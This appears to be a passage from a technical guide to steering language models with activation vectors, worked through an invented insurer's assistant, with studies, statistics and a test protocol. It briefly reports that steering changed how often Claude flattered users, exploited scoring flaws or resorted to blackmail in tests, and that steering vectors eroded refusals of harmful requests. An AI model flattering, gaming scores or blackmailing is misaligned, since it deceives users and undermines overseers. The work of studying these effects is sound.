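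Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, reran the test on Llama-3.1-8B and found that much depended on a detail. Every prompt ended with the same four template tokens, which mark the start of the assistant's turn, and the original study had always recorded activations at the third. These are the shares of concepts that they steered successfully, in per cent, when they varied only the token:

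| Concept class | Third token (original) | First token | Token chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3 | 74.5 | 72.7 |
| Loved places | 20.0 | 76.7 | 77.9 |
| Personas | 62.5 | 46.4 | 62.7 |
| Experts | 54.7 | 36.3 | 78.6 |
| Moods | 99.0 | 72.5 | 99.0 |
| Average | 49.3 | 61.3 | 78.2 |

For the last column, they chose a token at each layer by how much attention it paid to the phrase that introduced the concept, such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage." They also weighted the training examples by this attention. A phrase about fear of snakes changes the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" a lot and the answer to "What color is the sky?" very little, so the two examples shouldn't count equally. The complete method steered about 95% of the concepts.

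This makes the finding on larger models less certain. If the third token suited newer and larger models better, some of their advantage came from how the researchers built the vectors. The insurer avoids choosing a single token by averaging over all the reply tokens. The high score for moods is encouraging, but a noticeably angry or joyful reply is a much larger change than a slightly more formal one.

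### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

UC San Diego notes that Beaglehole's team couldn't test closed commercial models such as Claude. Anthropic has access to Claude's activations, and in April 2026 it published a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had offered to customers. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token on, then over all the stories for that emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. To reduce confounds, they also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text.

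Researchers tested the vectors on 64 activities, ranging from "be trusted with something important to someone" to defrauding elderly people. They asked the model which activity it would prefer in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs and converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They then steered on the tokens of half the activities, across several middle layers and at half the average activation norm. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Against an activity with the same original score, a steered activity's win rate would change from 50% to about 77% and 15%, respectively. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated strongly with how well each vector's activation had predicted the model's preferences before steering (r = 0.85).

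These scores come from comparing the logits of "A" and "B", which can exaggerate the change a reader would notice. Suppose "A" has a logit of 2.0 and "B" has 1.8. Adding 0.3 to the logit of "B" reverses the choice. In free text, adding 0.3 to one word's logit may change nothing if another word's logit is two points higher.

Beyond forced choices, Sofroniew and colleagues also report that emotion vectors changed how often Claude flattered users, exploited flaws in how a task was scored, or resorted to blackmail in test scenarios. They add that none of this implies that the model feels anything. Giving a model an emotional tone can change what it does as well as how it sounds, so a company that wants a warmer assistant should test both.

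### Character traits

Chen and colleagues' persona vectors can target traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), applying a vector with negative strength suppresses the trait after training. This could help if fine-tuning has introduced the trait by accident. For example, if the insurer trained its assistant on old chat logs and the model began to agree with every customer who insisted a claim was covered, the engineer could subtract a sycophancy vector while she repaired the training data.

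Im and Li's 7.58-point gap for corrigibility is a better guide to the size of such effects in free text. But it compares steering in two opposite directions, so it overstates what the insurer would gain by steering an ordinary reply in one direction. Activation capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60%, which is a more direct measure of what a company might achieve, at least on prompts written to provoke such responses.

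A vector may reduce invented facts, but it can't add information the model lacks. If the model doesn't have the excess on an insurance policy, for example, a vector may make it more likely to say so.

### Truthfulness

Inference-time intervention (2023) made models more truthful on TruthfulQA and helped establish steering as a practical idea. Wang and Veitch later questioned the method's choice of attention heads.

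In Xu and colleagues' later tests, the best gain was about 12 points on multiple-choice questions but only 2.45 points on free-form answers. A company that saw only the multiple-choice result would greatly overestimate the gain in free-form answers.

*SteeringControl* (2025) tested five popular steering methods on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for various safety-related behaviours. Success depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour, and poor combinations severely disrupted behaviours they were not meant to change. No method was a safe default, so one model's gain on TruthfulQA is weak evidence of how another model will respond.

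None of these results would justify using a truthfulness vector to make the assistant answer questions about the insurer's policies correctly. The assistant needs the policy text in its prompt to do that.

### Reasoning length

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often at far greater length than the question needs, and the operator pays to generate all of it. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) notes that some models produce long workings even for "What is 2 + 3?", repeating calculations and checking obviously correct results. To shorten these workings, its method adds the average difference between activations from short and long workings of the same kind. A related method, Manifold Steering, removes noise from the direction that makes a model reconsider its work before using that direction to steer.

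*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) steered models with a negative strength on general knowledge questions and on the easiest level of a mathematics benchmark. The models used significantly fewer reasoning tokens and performed as well as before. Models tend to overthink these questions, so there was a lot of reasoning to cut.

Steering has more room to reduce accuracy on harder questions. *Reflection Steering* (2026), which targets the passages where a model rechecks itself, preserved accuracy best in mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, it also saved tokens, but the study could not establish that accuracy stayed within one percentage point. This doesn't mean that accuracy fell. If steering changed one answer in ten between right and wrong, the standard error of the accuracy difference over a single pass through the 198 questions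 would be about 2.2 points. A company that needs to guarantee accuracy within one point has to test far more questions.

A test of token savings also has to count all the tokens each method generates. *VERS* (2026) compares methods on the same questions, model and token budget, and its count for a rival method includes trial answers that the method generates and then discards. Retries should be counted too, because a 30% saving per attempt disappears if about 43% of answers need a second attempt.

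### What has resisted steering

A failed attempt is weak evidence that a property can't be steered. Davarmanesh and colleagues could steer only about one fear in ten with the original token, but about three in four after changing it. Li and colleagues' claim that some concepts can't be steered may still be true, but anyone who claims this about a particular concept should first try more than one way of building the vector.

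A better reason to doubt that a control vector can add knowledge is that the vector is the same for every customer, while the right answer about an insurance excess depends on the customer's policy. Subramani and colleagues stored whole sentences in vectors, but each vector held only one. Stolfo and colleagues used a single vector for an instruction to end with a specific sentence, which varied from prompt to prompt (for example, "Hope you agree with me" or "Is there anything else I can help you with?"). Steering was unreliable for this instruction, probably because averaging over the prompts left no particular sentence in the vector.

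Improvements in multi-step skills are harder to interpret. *COMPASS* reports better mathematical reasoning, and Davarmanesh and colleagues cite the 512-concept study as evidence that steering can improve coding. In both cases the vector may only make the model use an ability it already has. Shih and colleagues found that a large vector could force Qwen to give the right answer without encoding the task, so a higher score doesn't show that the model has learned a procedure. A convincing demonstration would need a task that the unsteered model fails under any prompt and whose intermediate steps researchers can check.

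Large models can also recover from steering. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* tested this by steering models toward topics unrelated to the user's question. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke off, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and went back to the question while the steering was still active. Smaller Llama and Gemma models rarely did this. This test differs from the one that found larger models more steerable, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Here the vector conflicted with the user's request, whereas a model can usually answer a question while sounding afraid of marriage.

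Steering the insurer's assistant to refuse legal questions conflicts with what customers ask for, while steering it toward formality does not. The 8-billion-parameter assistant is unlikely to return to the customer's request partway through a refusal. If the company moves to a 70-billion-parameter model, it should read whole replies and not just their first sentences, because a reply that begins with a polite refusal might end with instructions for suing the landlord.

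### The evidence by property

| Property | Best evidence | Size of effect | Known cost | Tested outside the data used to build the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Stolfo and colleagues, four models | Compliance without a written instruction rose from about 10% to about 30% (free text) | Slightly lower quality, occasional nonsense | Separate prompts, same benchmark |
| Length | Stolfo and colleagues, Phi-3 | 324 words cut to 81 in one example (free text) | Loss of detail | Yes, on numerical limits |
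| Required or forbidden words | Stolfo and colleagues, Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B | More required words, fewer forbidden ones (free text) | A separate vector for each word | Separate prompts, same benchmark |
| Moods, fears and personas | Davarmanesh and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | About 95% of 512 concepts (free text) | Strength needs tuning for each concept and model | One benchmark, several Llama and Qwen models |
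| Emotion | Sofroniew and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +212 and −303 Elo points (choices) | Can change conduct, including flattery | Yes, from stories to choices of activity |
| Character traits | Im and Li, corrigibility | 7.58 points out of ten between opposite pushes (free text) | Can worsen answers that were already good | Free answers about the same trait |
| Truthfulness | Xu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | About 12 points (multiple choice), 2.45 points (free text) | Lower fluency with trained methods | One benchmark |
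| Reasoning length | *Reflection Steering* | Fewer tokens, with accuracy best preserved in mathematics (final answers) | Possible loss of accuracy on hard science questions | Yes, token savings carried over to science questions |

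## Testing whether the change repeats and what else it changes

The insurer's engineer has found settings that made replies more formal on average over 50 messages. Before customers read the steered replies, she has to find out how often steering fails to make a reply more formal and what else it changes about the assistant.

### Three kinds of repetition

A change can repeat when she runs the same prompt again. Chat assistants usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the message about the stolen bicycle can get a formal reply on Monday and a chatty one on Tuesday. She can measure this by running each message several times at the sampling settings used in production. (With random sampling switched off, the replies should be nearly identical, though batching requests together can still cause small numerical differences.)

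A change can also repeat on new prompts of the same kind, such as other customers' questions about stolen bicycles. To check this, she needs messages that were not used to build or tune the vector.

The change is hardest to repeat in new settings. The company may rewrite the system prompt or move to a newer model, and customers may write in Polish or send twenty messages in a row. Good results in one setting don't guarantee them in another, so she has to repeat the test in each.

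### Why an average hides failures

Suppose she grades the formality of the reply to each message, with and without steering, on a ten-point scale. Steering raises the grade by 0.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Zero is half a standard deviation below that average, so if the changes are roughly normally distributed, steering would make about 31% of the replies less formal.

Very different outcomes can have the same average and standard deviation. If half of the replies rise by 2.4 points and half move the wrong way, falling by 0.8, the average change is still 0.8 and the standard deviation 1.6. Both are also the same if a fifth of the replies rise by 4 points and the rest don't change, but then none move the wrong way. She therefore has to count directly how many replies move the wrong way.

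Some of the backward shifts will be accidents of random sampling. Suppose that repeated runs of one message give shifts with a standard deviation of 1.2. If this noise is independent of the real differences between messages, those differences have a standard deviation of √(1.6² − 1.2²) = 1.06. If they are also normally distributed, steering really works backwards on about 22% of messages, and the rest of the 31% comes from noise. Averaging several runs per message reduces the noise.

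### How many prompts move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues made this problem widely known in 2024 with *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built difference-in-means vectors from multiple-choice pairs for Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat, and found that on a significant share of inputs, the vectors shifted the models' behavior opposite to the intended direction.

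In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun looked for the causes, using the same Llama model and 36 of the same behaviours. For each behaviour, Braun built a vector from 250 pairs, added it at layer 13 with strength 1, and tested it on 500 other questions. Braun measured how much the vector changed the logit difference between the answer that shows the behaviour and the one that doesn't. Reading logits involves no random sampling, so sampling noise can't explain the failures.

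Between 29% and 43% of the test questions moved the wrong way, depending on the kind of prompt Braun used to build the vectors. For individual behaviours, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. Even for the six most steerable behaviours, which had average gains of 2.12 to 3.15 in the logit difference, 9.5% to 22.5% of questions moved the wrong way. For the six least steerable, about half did, as one would expect if the vectors were useless.

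A shift in the wrong direction doesn't always change the answer. If the logit difference falls from 5.0 to 4.8, the model almost certainly still gives the same answer, so these shares probably overstate the failures a user would notice. They also come from a 2023 model and one-token answers. The insurer shouldn't expect a third of its replies to get worse, but it has good reason to count how many do.

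Vectors built from different kinds of prompt mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours, with correlations above 0.8 in many cases. But they didn't fail on the same questions, and the results of some pairs of vectors were negatively correlated across questions. So if the engineer rebuilds her vector, she can't assume that her old list of problem messages still applies.

### Warning signs in the training pairs

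Braun found two measurements that predict unreliable steering, and the engineer can compute both from activations she has already recorded. One is d′, which measures how well the vector separates the two sides of the pairs. The other is how closely the difference within each pair aligns with the vector.

A simple ratio captures the second measurement. The length of a difference-in-means vector equals the average, over all pairs, of each difference's length times its cosine similarity to the vector. If the differences have similar lengths, then

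average length of the differences / length of v ≈ 1 / average cosine similarity

For the two pairs in the earlier example, the differences (1, 0, 0) and (3, 2, 0) have lengths of 1 and 3.61, which average 2.30. The vector (2, 1, 0) has a length of 2.24, so the ratio is 2.30 / 2.24 = 1.03 and the pairs agree almost perfectly. Real pairs agree less, and in Braun's data the ratio was around 2 for the most steerable behaviours and above 4 for the least, which corresponds to average cosine similarities of roughly 0.5 and under 0.25.

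The lengths of the differences varied by similar proportions for steerable and unsteerable behaviours. This suggests the main problem was the direction, which adjusting the strength for each input wouldn't have fixed. Braun concludes that a single fixed direction is too simple for some behaviours, which supports Li and colleagues' case for letting the direction vary with context.

The ratio can also be misleading. Adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts made the differences agree more closely but did not make steering more reliable, so the engineer should compare ratios only between vectors built from the same kind of prompt. A poor ratio is a reason to rewrite the pairs, but a vector with a good ratio still needs testing.

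### Carrying a vector into a new setting

According to Braun's summary, Tan and colleagues also tested vectors after adding instructions to the system or user message that either encouraged or opposed the behaviour. The vectors' effects were consistently smaller than without these instructions. Vectors generalised best when the model already showed the behaviour without steering. This is mildly encouraging for the insurer, whose assistant is already formal most of the time, although Im and Li's results suggest that steering can make replies that are already formal worse.

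Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more systematically in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They wanted models to admit in their written reasoning that the prompt contained a hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. The hint always pointed to a wrong answer. They used four kinds of hint and three sets of multiple-choice questions, and tested vectors built in one setting on the others.

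Steering worked reliably on only the largest of the three models. On Gemma-3 12B, with the professor hint, the share of reasoning texts that mentioned the hint rose by 26 percentage points on general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 10 points on a set of difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) and 6 points on expert science questions (GPQA). With 129 to 165 test questions per setting, a 6-point gain is only eight to ten questions. In the same test on Gemma-3 4B, the share barely changed on any of the sets.

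Where steering worked, it hardly mattered how the vector was built. A vector built for one kind of hint did about as well on another kind as a vector built for that kind. Four ways of building the vector gave gains of 24 to 28 points on MMLU. So if the formality vector fails in a new setting, a vector built for that setting may fail too, and if it works, the company may not need a separate one. Yoo and colleagues' results with plain addition across languages are consistent with this.

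Nguyen and colleagues counted changes in both directions. Suppose that under steering, 45 of 150 reasoning texts start mentioning the hint and 30 stop. The net gain is 10 percentage points, but steering changed half of the texts. In several of their tests, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Counting only the gains would have made a random disturbance look like a success.

They also checked whether steering had made the models rely more on the hints. On MMLU, Gemma-3 12B chose the hinted answer 32% of the time before steering and 35% after. The share of those answers whose reasoning didn't mention the hint fell from 31% to 5%, so the steering seems to have done roughly what they intended.

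### The same method on another model

If the insurer changes models, it needs a new vector, and the method that produced the old one may not work on the new model. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested three steering methods that earlier papers had tested on only a few models. It covered up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

Two of the methods were function vectors and task vectors, which replace the worked examples in a prompt with a vector. They used 11 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word into French. For each combination of model and task, they compared steered accuracy without examples to unsteered accuracy with five examples. This table gives the percentage of combinations in which steering recovered at least the stated share of that accuracy:

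| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

The results for the best settings are optimistic, because Da Silva and colleagues took the highest score from a large search. For function vectors, they tried eight strengths and eight numbers of attention heads at every layer, which makes 2,048 settings for a 32-layer model. Even so, steering recovered 90% of the accuracy in only about half of the combinations. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks. Training a model to follow instructions tended to help function vectors and hurt task vectors.

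The third method, DoLa, favours factual answers by comparing the next-token predictions of the last layer with those of an earlier one, rather than by using a control vector. The original paper reported that DoLa raised one truthfulness score for Llama 7B from 0.41 to 0.64. Da Silva and colleagues found an error in how the scores had been added up, and the corrected figure was 0.52. On Qwen 2 72B, DoLa lowered the same score from 0.63 to 0.46.

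None of this measures how well a difference-in-means vector controls tone, so the percentages don't apply to the insurer's case. More importantly, Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' depth, vocabulary, attention design and other features, and found no difference that explained where steering worked. The engineer therefore can't tell from a new model's specifications whether her method will work on it.

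### Accuracy, fluency and tool calls

Moderate steering usually lowers accuracy on standard benchmarks only slightly. The 2024 paper that introduced Contrastive Activation Addition reported a loss of only a couple of percentage points on MMLU at strengths of 1 and −1, though large strengths made free text worse. Nguyen and colleagues found that accuracy rose in some settings and fell in others, by 7 points at most. Repetitive or incoherent reasoning became 2 to 3 percentage points more common on average, but they had already excluded questions on which the unsteered model produced such text, so steering could hardly have made it less common.

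Harabor, Ye and colleagues warn in *Ghost Hunt*, a forum post from November 2026, that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. This is probably partly because written answers are longer. If steering gave each generated token a 0.1% chance of starting a repetitive loop, a test that checks only the first token would almost never detect the problem, but about 26% of 300-token replies would contain a loop.

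General tests of instruction following don't cover the insurer's own rules either. If the system prompt requires replies under 120 words and forbids quoting a payout figure, the engineer can check both with a script. She should also test messages in which customers give instructions, such as "please answer in Polish" or "just yes or no".

The assistant may also call tools by writing structured requests for other software to carry out. To look up a claim, it might write JSON with the claim number and the customer's date of birth. A vector for formal English acts on these tokens too and might turn "02/03/1981" into "2 March 1981", which the claims system can't read. A script can compare the tool calls in steered and unsteered runs. Turning the vector off while the model writes a tool call reduces the risk, though earlier steered text still influences the call.

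Long conversations need their own test because each steered reply becomes context for the next. If she replays old transcripts and steers only the last reply, the earlier replies will be unsteered and she'll miss any effect that builds up over the conversation. The steered assistant has to write every reply itself, with another language model playing the customer. She can then grade the replies at turns 1, 5, 10 and 20 separately.

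### Effects on refusals

Control vectors built for harmless purposes can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Steering Externalities* (2026) measured this for two such vectors, one for general compliance and one for answering in JSON. The requests came from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench and contained no tricks to get around the models' safety training. These are the percentages that each model refused:

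| Model | Unsteered | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 85 | 79 | 75 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 25 | 11 | 23 |
| Gemma-7B-it | 85 | 53 | 70 |

A formatting vector reducing refusals is more surprising than a compliance vector doing so. The sizes of the reductions are uncertain. All the percentages are whole numbers, which suggests about 100 requests per model, so the 2-point fall for Llama-3 may be just two requests. Still, refusals fell in all six comparisons. The purpose of the vector doesn't reliably predict which falls are largest, since on Llama-2 the JSON vector reduced refusals more than the compliance vector did.

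*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) relates such effects to the refusal direction, the direction in a model's activations associated with declining harmful requests. Vectors that pointed partly along it tended to make the model safer, and those that pointed partly against it made the model less safe. Larger models were significantly more sensitive to this overlap. The engineer can check the cosine similarity between her formality vector and her model's refusal direction in seconds, but she still has to test the replies.

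Training the vector differently may prevent this problem. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) trains a vector with three penalties. The first applies if steering makes refusal words less likely on harmful prompts. The second applies if steering makes them more likely on harmless prompts, because the vector could otherwise protect refusals by making the model refuse everything. The third preserves the intended effect.

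Adding a refusal vector to every input has the opposite side effect, too many refusals. To avoid this, *AlphaSteer* (2025) computes the added vector from the activation h as s = Δh, where Δ is a learned matrix that maps the activations of harmless prompts to nearly zero. Suppose each activation has two entries, and the second is zero for harmless prompts and positive for harmful ones. If Δ has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), the added vector is (0, 0) for a harmless activation of (3, 0) and (0, 2) for a harmful activation of (3, 2). This method can replace the insurer's trigger, but the engineer would have to count false refusals in the same way.

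### A test protocol

For the insurer, a reasonable test has these steps:

1. Draw messages from real traffic that nobody used to build or tune the vector. Remove names and policy numbers but keep the typos, and keep messages from one customer out of both sets at once.
2. Write down the rule for passing.
3. Generate replies without steering, with only an added instruction in the prompt, with the control vector at several strengths, and with random vectors of equal norm. Run each message several times.
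4. Shuffle the replies, hide which version produced them, and grade them in full. Have people grade a sample to check the automatic grader.
5. Record the change for every message, count gains and losses separately, and read the worst replies.
6. Run the safety tests, tool calls and long conversations at the same strengths.

The rule for passing has to be set before testing because there will be many results to choose from. If a useless vector has an independent 5% chance of passing at each of five strengths, it has a 23% chance of passing at at least one. Hewitt's counterexamples still make it necessary to test several strengths, but a result that appears at one strength and not at neighbouring ones is suspect.

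The random vectors show how much of the change comes from simply disturbing the model. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 to any particular direction, so it carries almost no formality. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off hidden behaviours in 16 models using a direction they took from a probe. Comparing it with random directions showed that it worked no better, which they couldn't have known from the probe's results alone.

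A random vector can be a weak control, because the model may respond less to it than to directions that occur in ordinary text. For a stricter control, the engineer can swap the formal and casual labels in half of her pairs, recompute the vector and scale it to the original norm. The new vector keeps the kinds of variation found in her data but loses most of the formality.

### How many prompts are enough

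If she tests 300 messages and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the probability of 300 successes in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The probability is lower at any higher failure rate, so she can rule out rates above 1% with 95% confidence. In general, if she tests n messages and finds no failures, she can rule out rates above roughly 3/n. One failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

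This holds only if the 300 messages are independent and come from the traffic she cares about. Thirty messages run ten times each don't count as 300, because all ten runs of a message may succeed or fail for the same reason. A sample of English messages also doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate in Polish.

Smaller losses of accuracy take more data to rule out. If steering changes 5% of answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, it takes about 680 questions to rule out a loss of 2 percentage points with 95% confidence.

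### Testing the insurer's two vectors

All the results in this example are invented. The engineer first tests the rule about legal advice on 200 messages that ask for such advice. The unsteered model declines 176 of them. With the trigger and the refusal vector, it declines 190, because 16 messages change from answered to declined and two change from declined to answered. She checks whether the trigger fired on those two. If it didn't, the refusal vector didn't cause the change, and random sampling is the likely cause.

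She then tests 300 ordinary messages and finds no wrongful refusals, but 300 are too few to rule out a harmful failure rate. With 9,800 ordinary messages a day, a rate of 1% would turn away 98 customers, and even if the true rate were 0.5%, she would see no failures in 300 messages about 22% of the time. She therefore runs the trigger on 3,000 messages and reads the replies only where it fires. Messages such as "My solicitor needs my claim number" are rare in ordinary traffic, so she writes 100 of them and reports the results separately. The assistant wrongly refuses seven of these.

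For the formal register, she tests a floor on the projection at three levels, using 300 messages and 200 harmful requests. As a control, she adds random vectors that match the length of the middle floor's push at each token. Her rule allows at most 15 replies with a formality score below 70 out of 100, and at most 30 that lose five points or more compared with the unsteered reply. It also allows at most three extra replies that fail to answer the question, and at most two fewer refusals of harmful requests.

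| Version | Average formality | Below 70 | Lost 5 points or more | Didn't answer | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 81 | 45 | – | 3 | 191 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 87 | 18 | 21 | 3 | 191 |
| Random vectors | 81 | 46 | 33 | 4 | 190 |
| Low floor | 84 | 33 | 12 | 3 | 190 |
| Middle floor | 89 | 12 | 15 | 4 | 184 |
| High floor | 92 | 6 | 24 | 17 | 171 |

The random vectors leave the average unchanged, but 33 replies still lose five points or more. Ordinary variation between runs could easily cause that many losses, so the 15 under the middle floor aren't worrying. The high floor gives the most formal replies, but it fails because 17 of them don't answer the question.

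The prompt instruction produced 18 replies below 70, just over the limit of 15, while the middle floor produced 12. This difference isn't enough to show that the vector is better. If the two versions disagreed on 20 messages and split them 13 to 7, a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in four.

The middle floor meets every requirement except the one on harmful requests. The steered model answers ten requests that the unsteered model refused, and refuses three that the unsteered model answered. This could be luck, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 10 to 3 about 9% of the time. The vector still fails, because she set the limit at two before she saw the results.

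She compares the formality vector with the refusal direction and finds that they point partly in opposite directions. Subtracting the part of the formality vector that lies along the refusal direction may solve the problem. She has to run the whole test again with the corrected vector, and with both vectors active together. She also needs new messages and new harmful requests, because the old ones have influenced the vector's design.

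## Choosing between a control vector, a prompt and fine-tuning

In the insurer's test, an instruction in the prompt kept replies formal almost as well as the middle floor did, so the engineer needs a reason to use a control vector instead. She could also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the replies she wants.

Full fine-tuning changes all 8 billion weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains far fewer numbers. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and learns two smaller matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the correction BA has rank 8, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, while W holds 16.8 million. Correcting two such matrices in each of 32 layers takes 4.2 million numbers, or about 8.4 megabytes.

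### What each option requires

| | Prompt | Control vector | Fine-tuning with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Text in and out | Activations during inference | Weights, or a provider that offers fine-tuning |
| Control | Good on capable models, hard to adjust finely | Adjustable by strength, but quality falls as strength rises | Can learn complicated rules, fixed after training |
| Cost per request | Extra prompt tokens | A vector addition per token at each steered layer | None if merged into the weights |
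| Data | None, though examples help | 100 to 200 pairs | Roughly a hundred good replies or more |
| Time to change | Minutes | Seconds for the strength, hours for a new vector | Hours or days |
| Resistance to users | Weakest | Acts whatever the user writes | Doesn't depend on an instruction in the prompt |
| Audit | Anyone can read it | 4,096 numbers that need testing | Millions of numbers that need testing |

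The extra tokens in a steering prompt matter less if the serving engine has a prefix cache. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), which trains control vectors and compares them with prompts, used steering prompts that averaged 93 tokens. At 10,000 messages a day, a prompt of that length would add 930,000 tokens to the insurer's traffic. But every request would begin with the same 93 tokens, so the engine could process them once and reuse the result.

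The time it takes to change a prompt, a control vector or a fine-tuned model is also misleading, because the engineer has to repeat her tests after any change. Editing a prompt takes a minute, but testing the new prompt takes as long as testing a new vector.

An auditor can read a prompt and see what the company intended. But the model may not follow the prompt, so the auditor still needs the test results.

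### How the options ranked on AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and many kinds of steering on 500 concepts. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 replies that included the concept, and the model to be steered wrote 72 ordinary replies. The researchers then tried to bring the concept into two chat models' answers to everyday instructions, at two layers of each model.

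A judge model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5. A zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. The steering methods were tested at 14 strengths. The best strength for each concept was chosen on five instructions and scored on five others.

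They also tested how well each method could detect the concept in a text. These are the results, with the steering scores averaged over the two layers:

| Method | Steering, Gemma-2-2B | Steering, Gemma-2-9B | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.938 |
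| Difference-in-means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.695 |
| Probe weights | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.940 |

(ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction to detect the concept and steer toward it at the same time. They ran full fine-tuning only on the smaller model and 20 concepts.)

A difference-in-means score of 0.24 is very low. If every answer scored either 0 or 1.5, only 16% would have succeeded. Prompting did far better, and its lead grew with model size. The sparse autoencoders did badly even though the concepts came from their own feature labels. Wu and colleagues partly blame those labels, which often describe particular words and miss broader ideas.

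Difference-in-means was the best method for detection. The probe was nearly as good, but it was almost useless for steering. This confirms on a large scale that a direction can separate texts without steering the model's output. It also suggests that the insurer may benefit more from using its model's activations to recognise legal questions than from modifying them.

AxBench may underrate a carefully built vector. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive replies and Gemma wrote the negative ones, in response to different instructions. The difference between their averages therefore includes the two models' differences in style and some differences in topic, which the insurer's matched pairs avoid. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also objects that the concepts are often too fine-grained and that the instructions were not designed to test them. *WAQS* (2026) gives an example in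 which the concept was references and citations within text, but the instruction asked for a web scraper. With a difference-in-means vector, Gemma-2-2B began "Let's dive into the world of web scraping!" and cited nothing. Formality should be easier to steer than citations because it can apply to any reply.

Other choices put the prompts at a disadvantage. Another model wrote them from a template, reproduced in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), that requires the concept "even if it doesn't directly answer the question or seems out of context". An engineer would probably do better by revising the prompt after reading the replies.

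### Judging interpretability methods by intervention

Matched training pairs didn't close the gap in a smaller comparison. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* that researchers should judge an explanation of a model's activations by whether acting on it works. For example, if raising a feature labelled "references to coffee" makes the model mention beans instead of coffee, the label is wrong.

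The tests measured how often raising a feature produced the intended topic and how coherent the text remained. They covered ten simple topics, including coffee, chess and yoga, and 210 open-ended prompts such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" They compared methods by the size of the edit relative to the activation, ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖.

The logit lens, which converts an activation into token scores with the unembedding matrix, was the best interpretability method overall. To steer the model, Bhalla and colleagues raised the score of a token such as "yoga" and converted the scores back into an activation. The logit lens and a trained variant produced the intended topic about 50% to 60% of the time while keeping coherence within one standard deviation of normal. Control vectors, built from 200 pairs of sentences, needed larger edits and did worse. Probes also did worse, though they had classified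 held-out sentences with 100% accuracy.

All of these methods did worse than asking the model to talk about the topic. On three harder targets (religious references, gendered language and French), prompting generally did best again, most clearly for French. The models were small by current standards and wrote only 30 tokens per prompt. Still, two studies with different data and scoring produced the same ranking, so AxBench's training data is less likely to explain the whole gap.

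### Later methods that narrow the gap

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RePS, which trains an intervention on preferences between replies, both to add a concept and to suppress it. On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, RePS substantially narrowed the gap with prompting but did not close it.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports a method that learns to reproduce the changes a steering prompt makes to the activations. The method beats prompting on two parts of AxBench, one for each size of Gemma. Its advantage came from getting more of the concept into the answers, but on the smaller model the answers became noticeably less relevant to the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, defend sparse autoencoders, which they brought close to LoRA's score by using supervision to select and label the features.

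All of these improvements rely on training or labelled data, so they are less simple than subtracting two averages. They also aren't evidence that the insurer's plain difference in means would beat a prompt.

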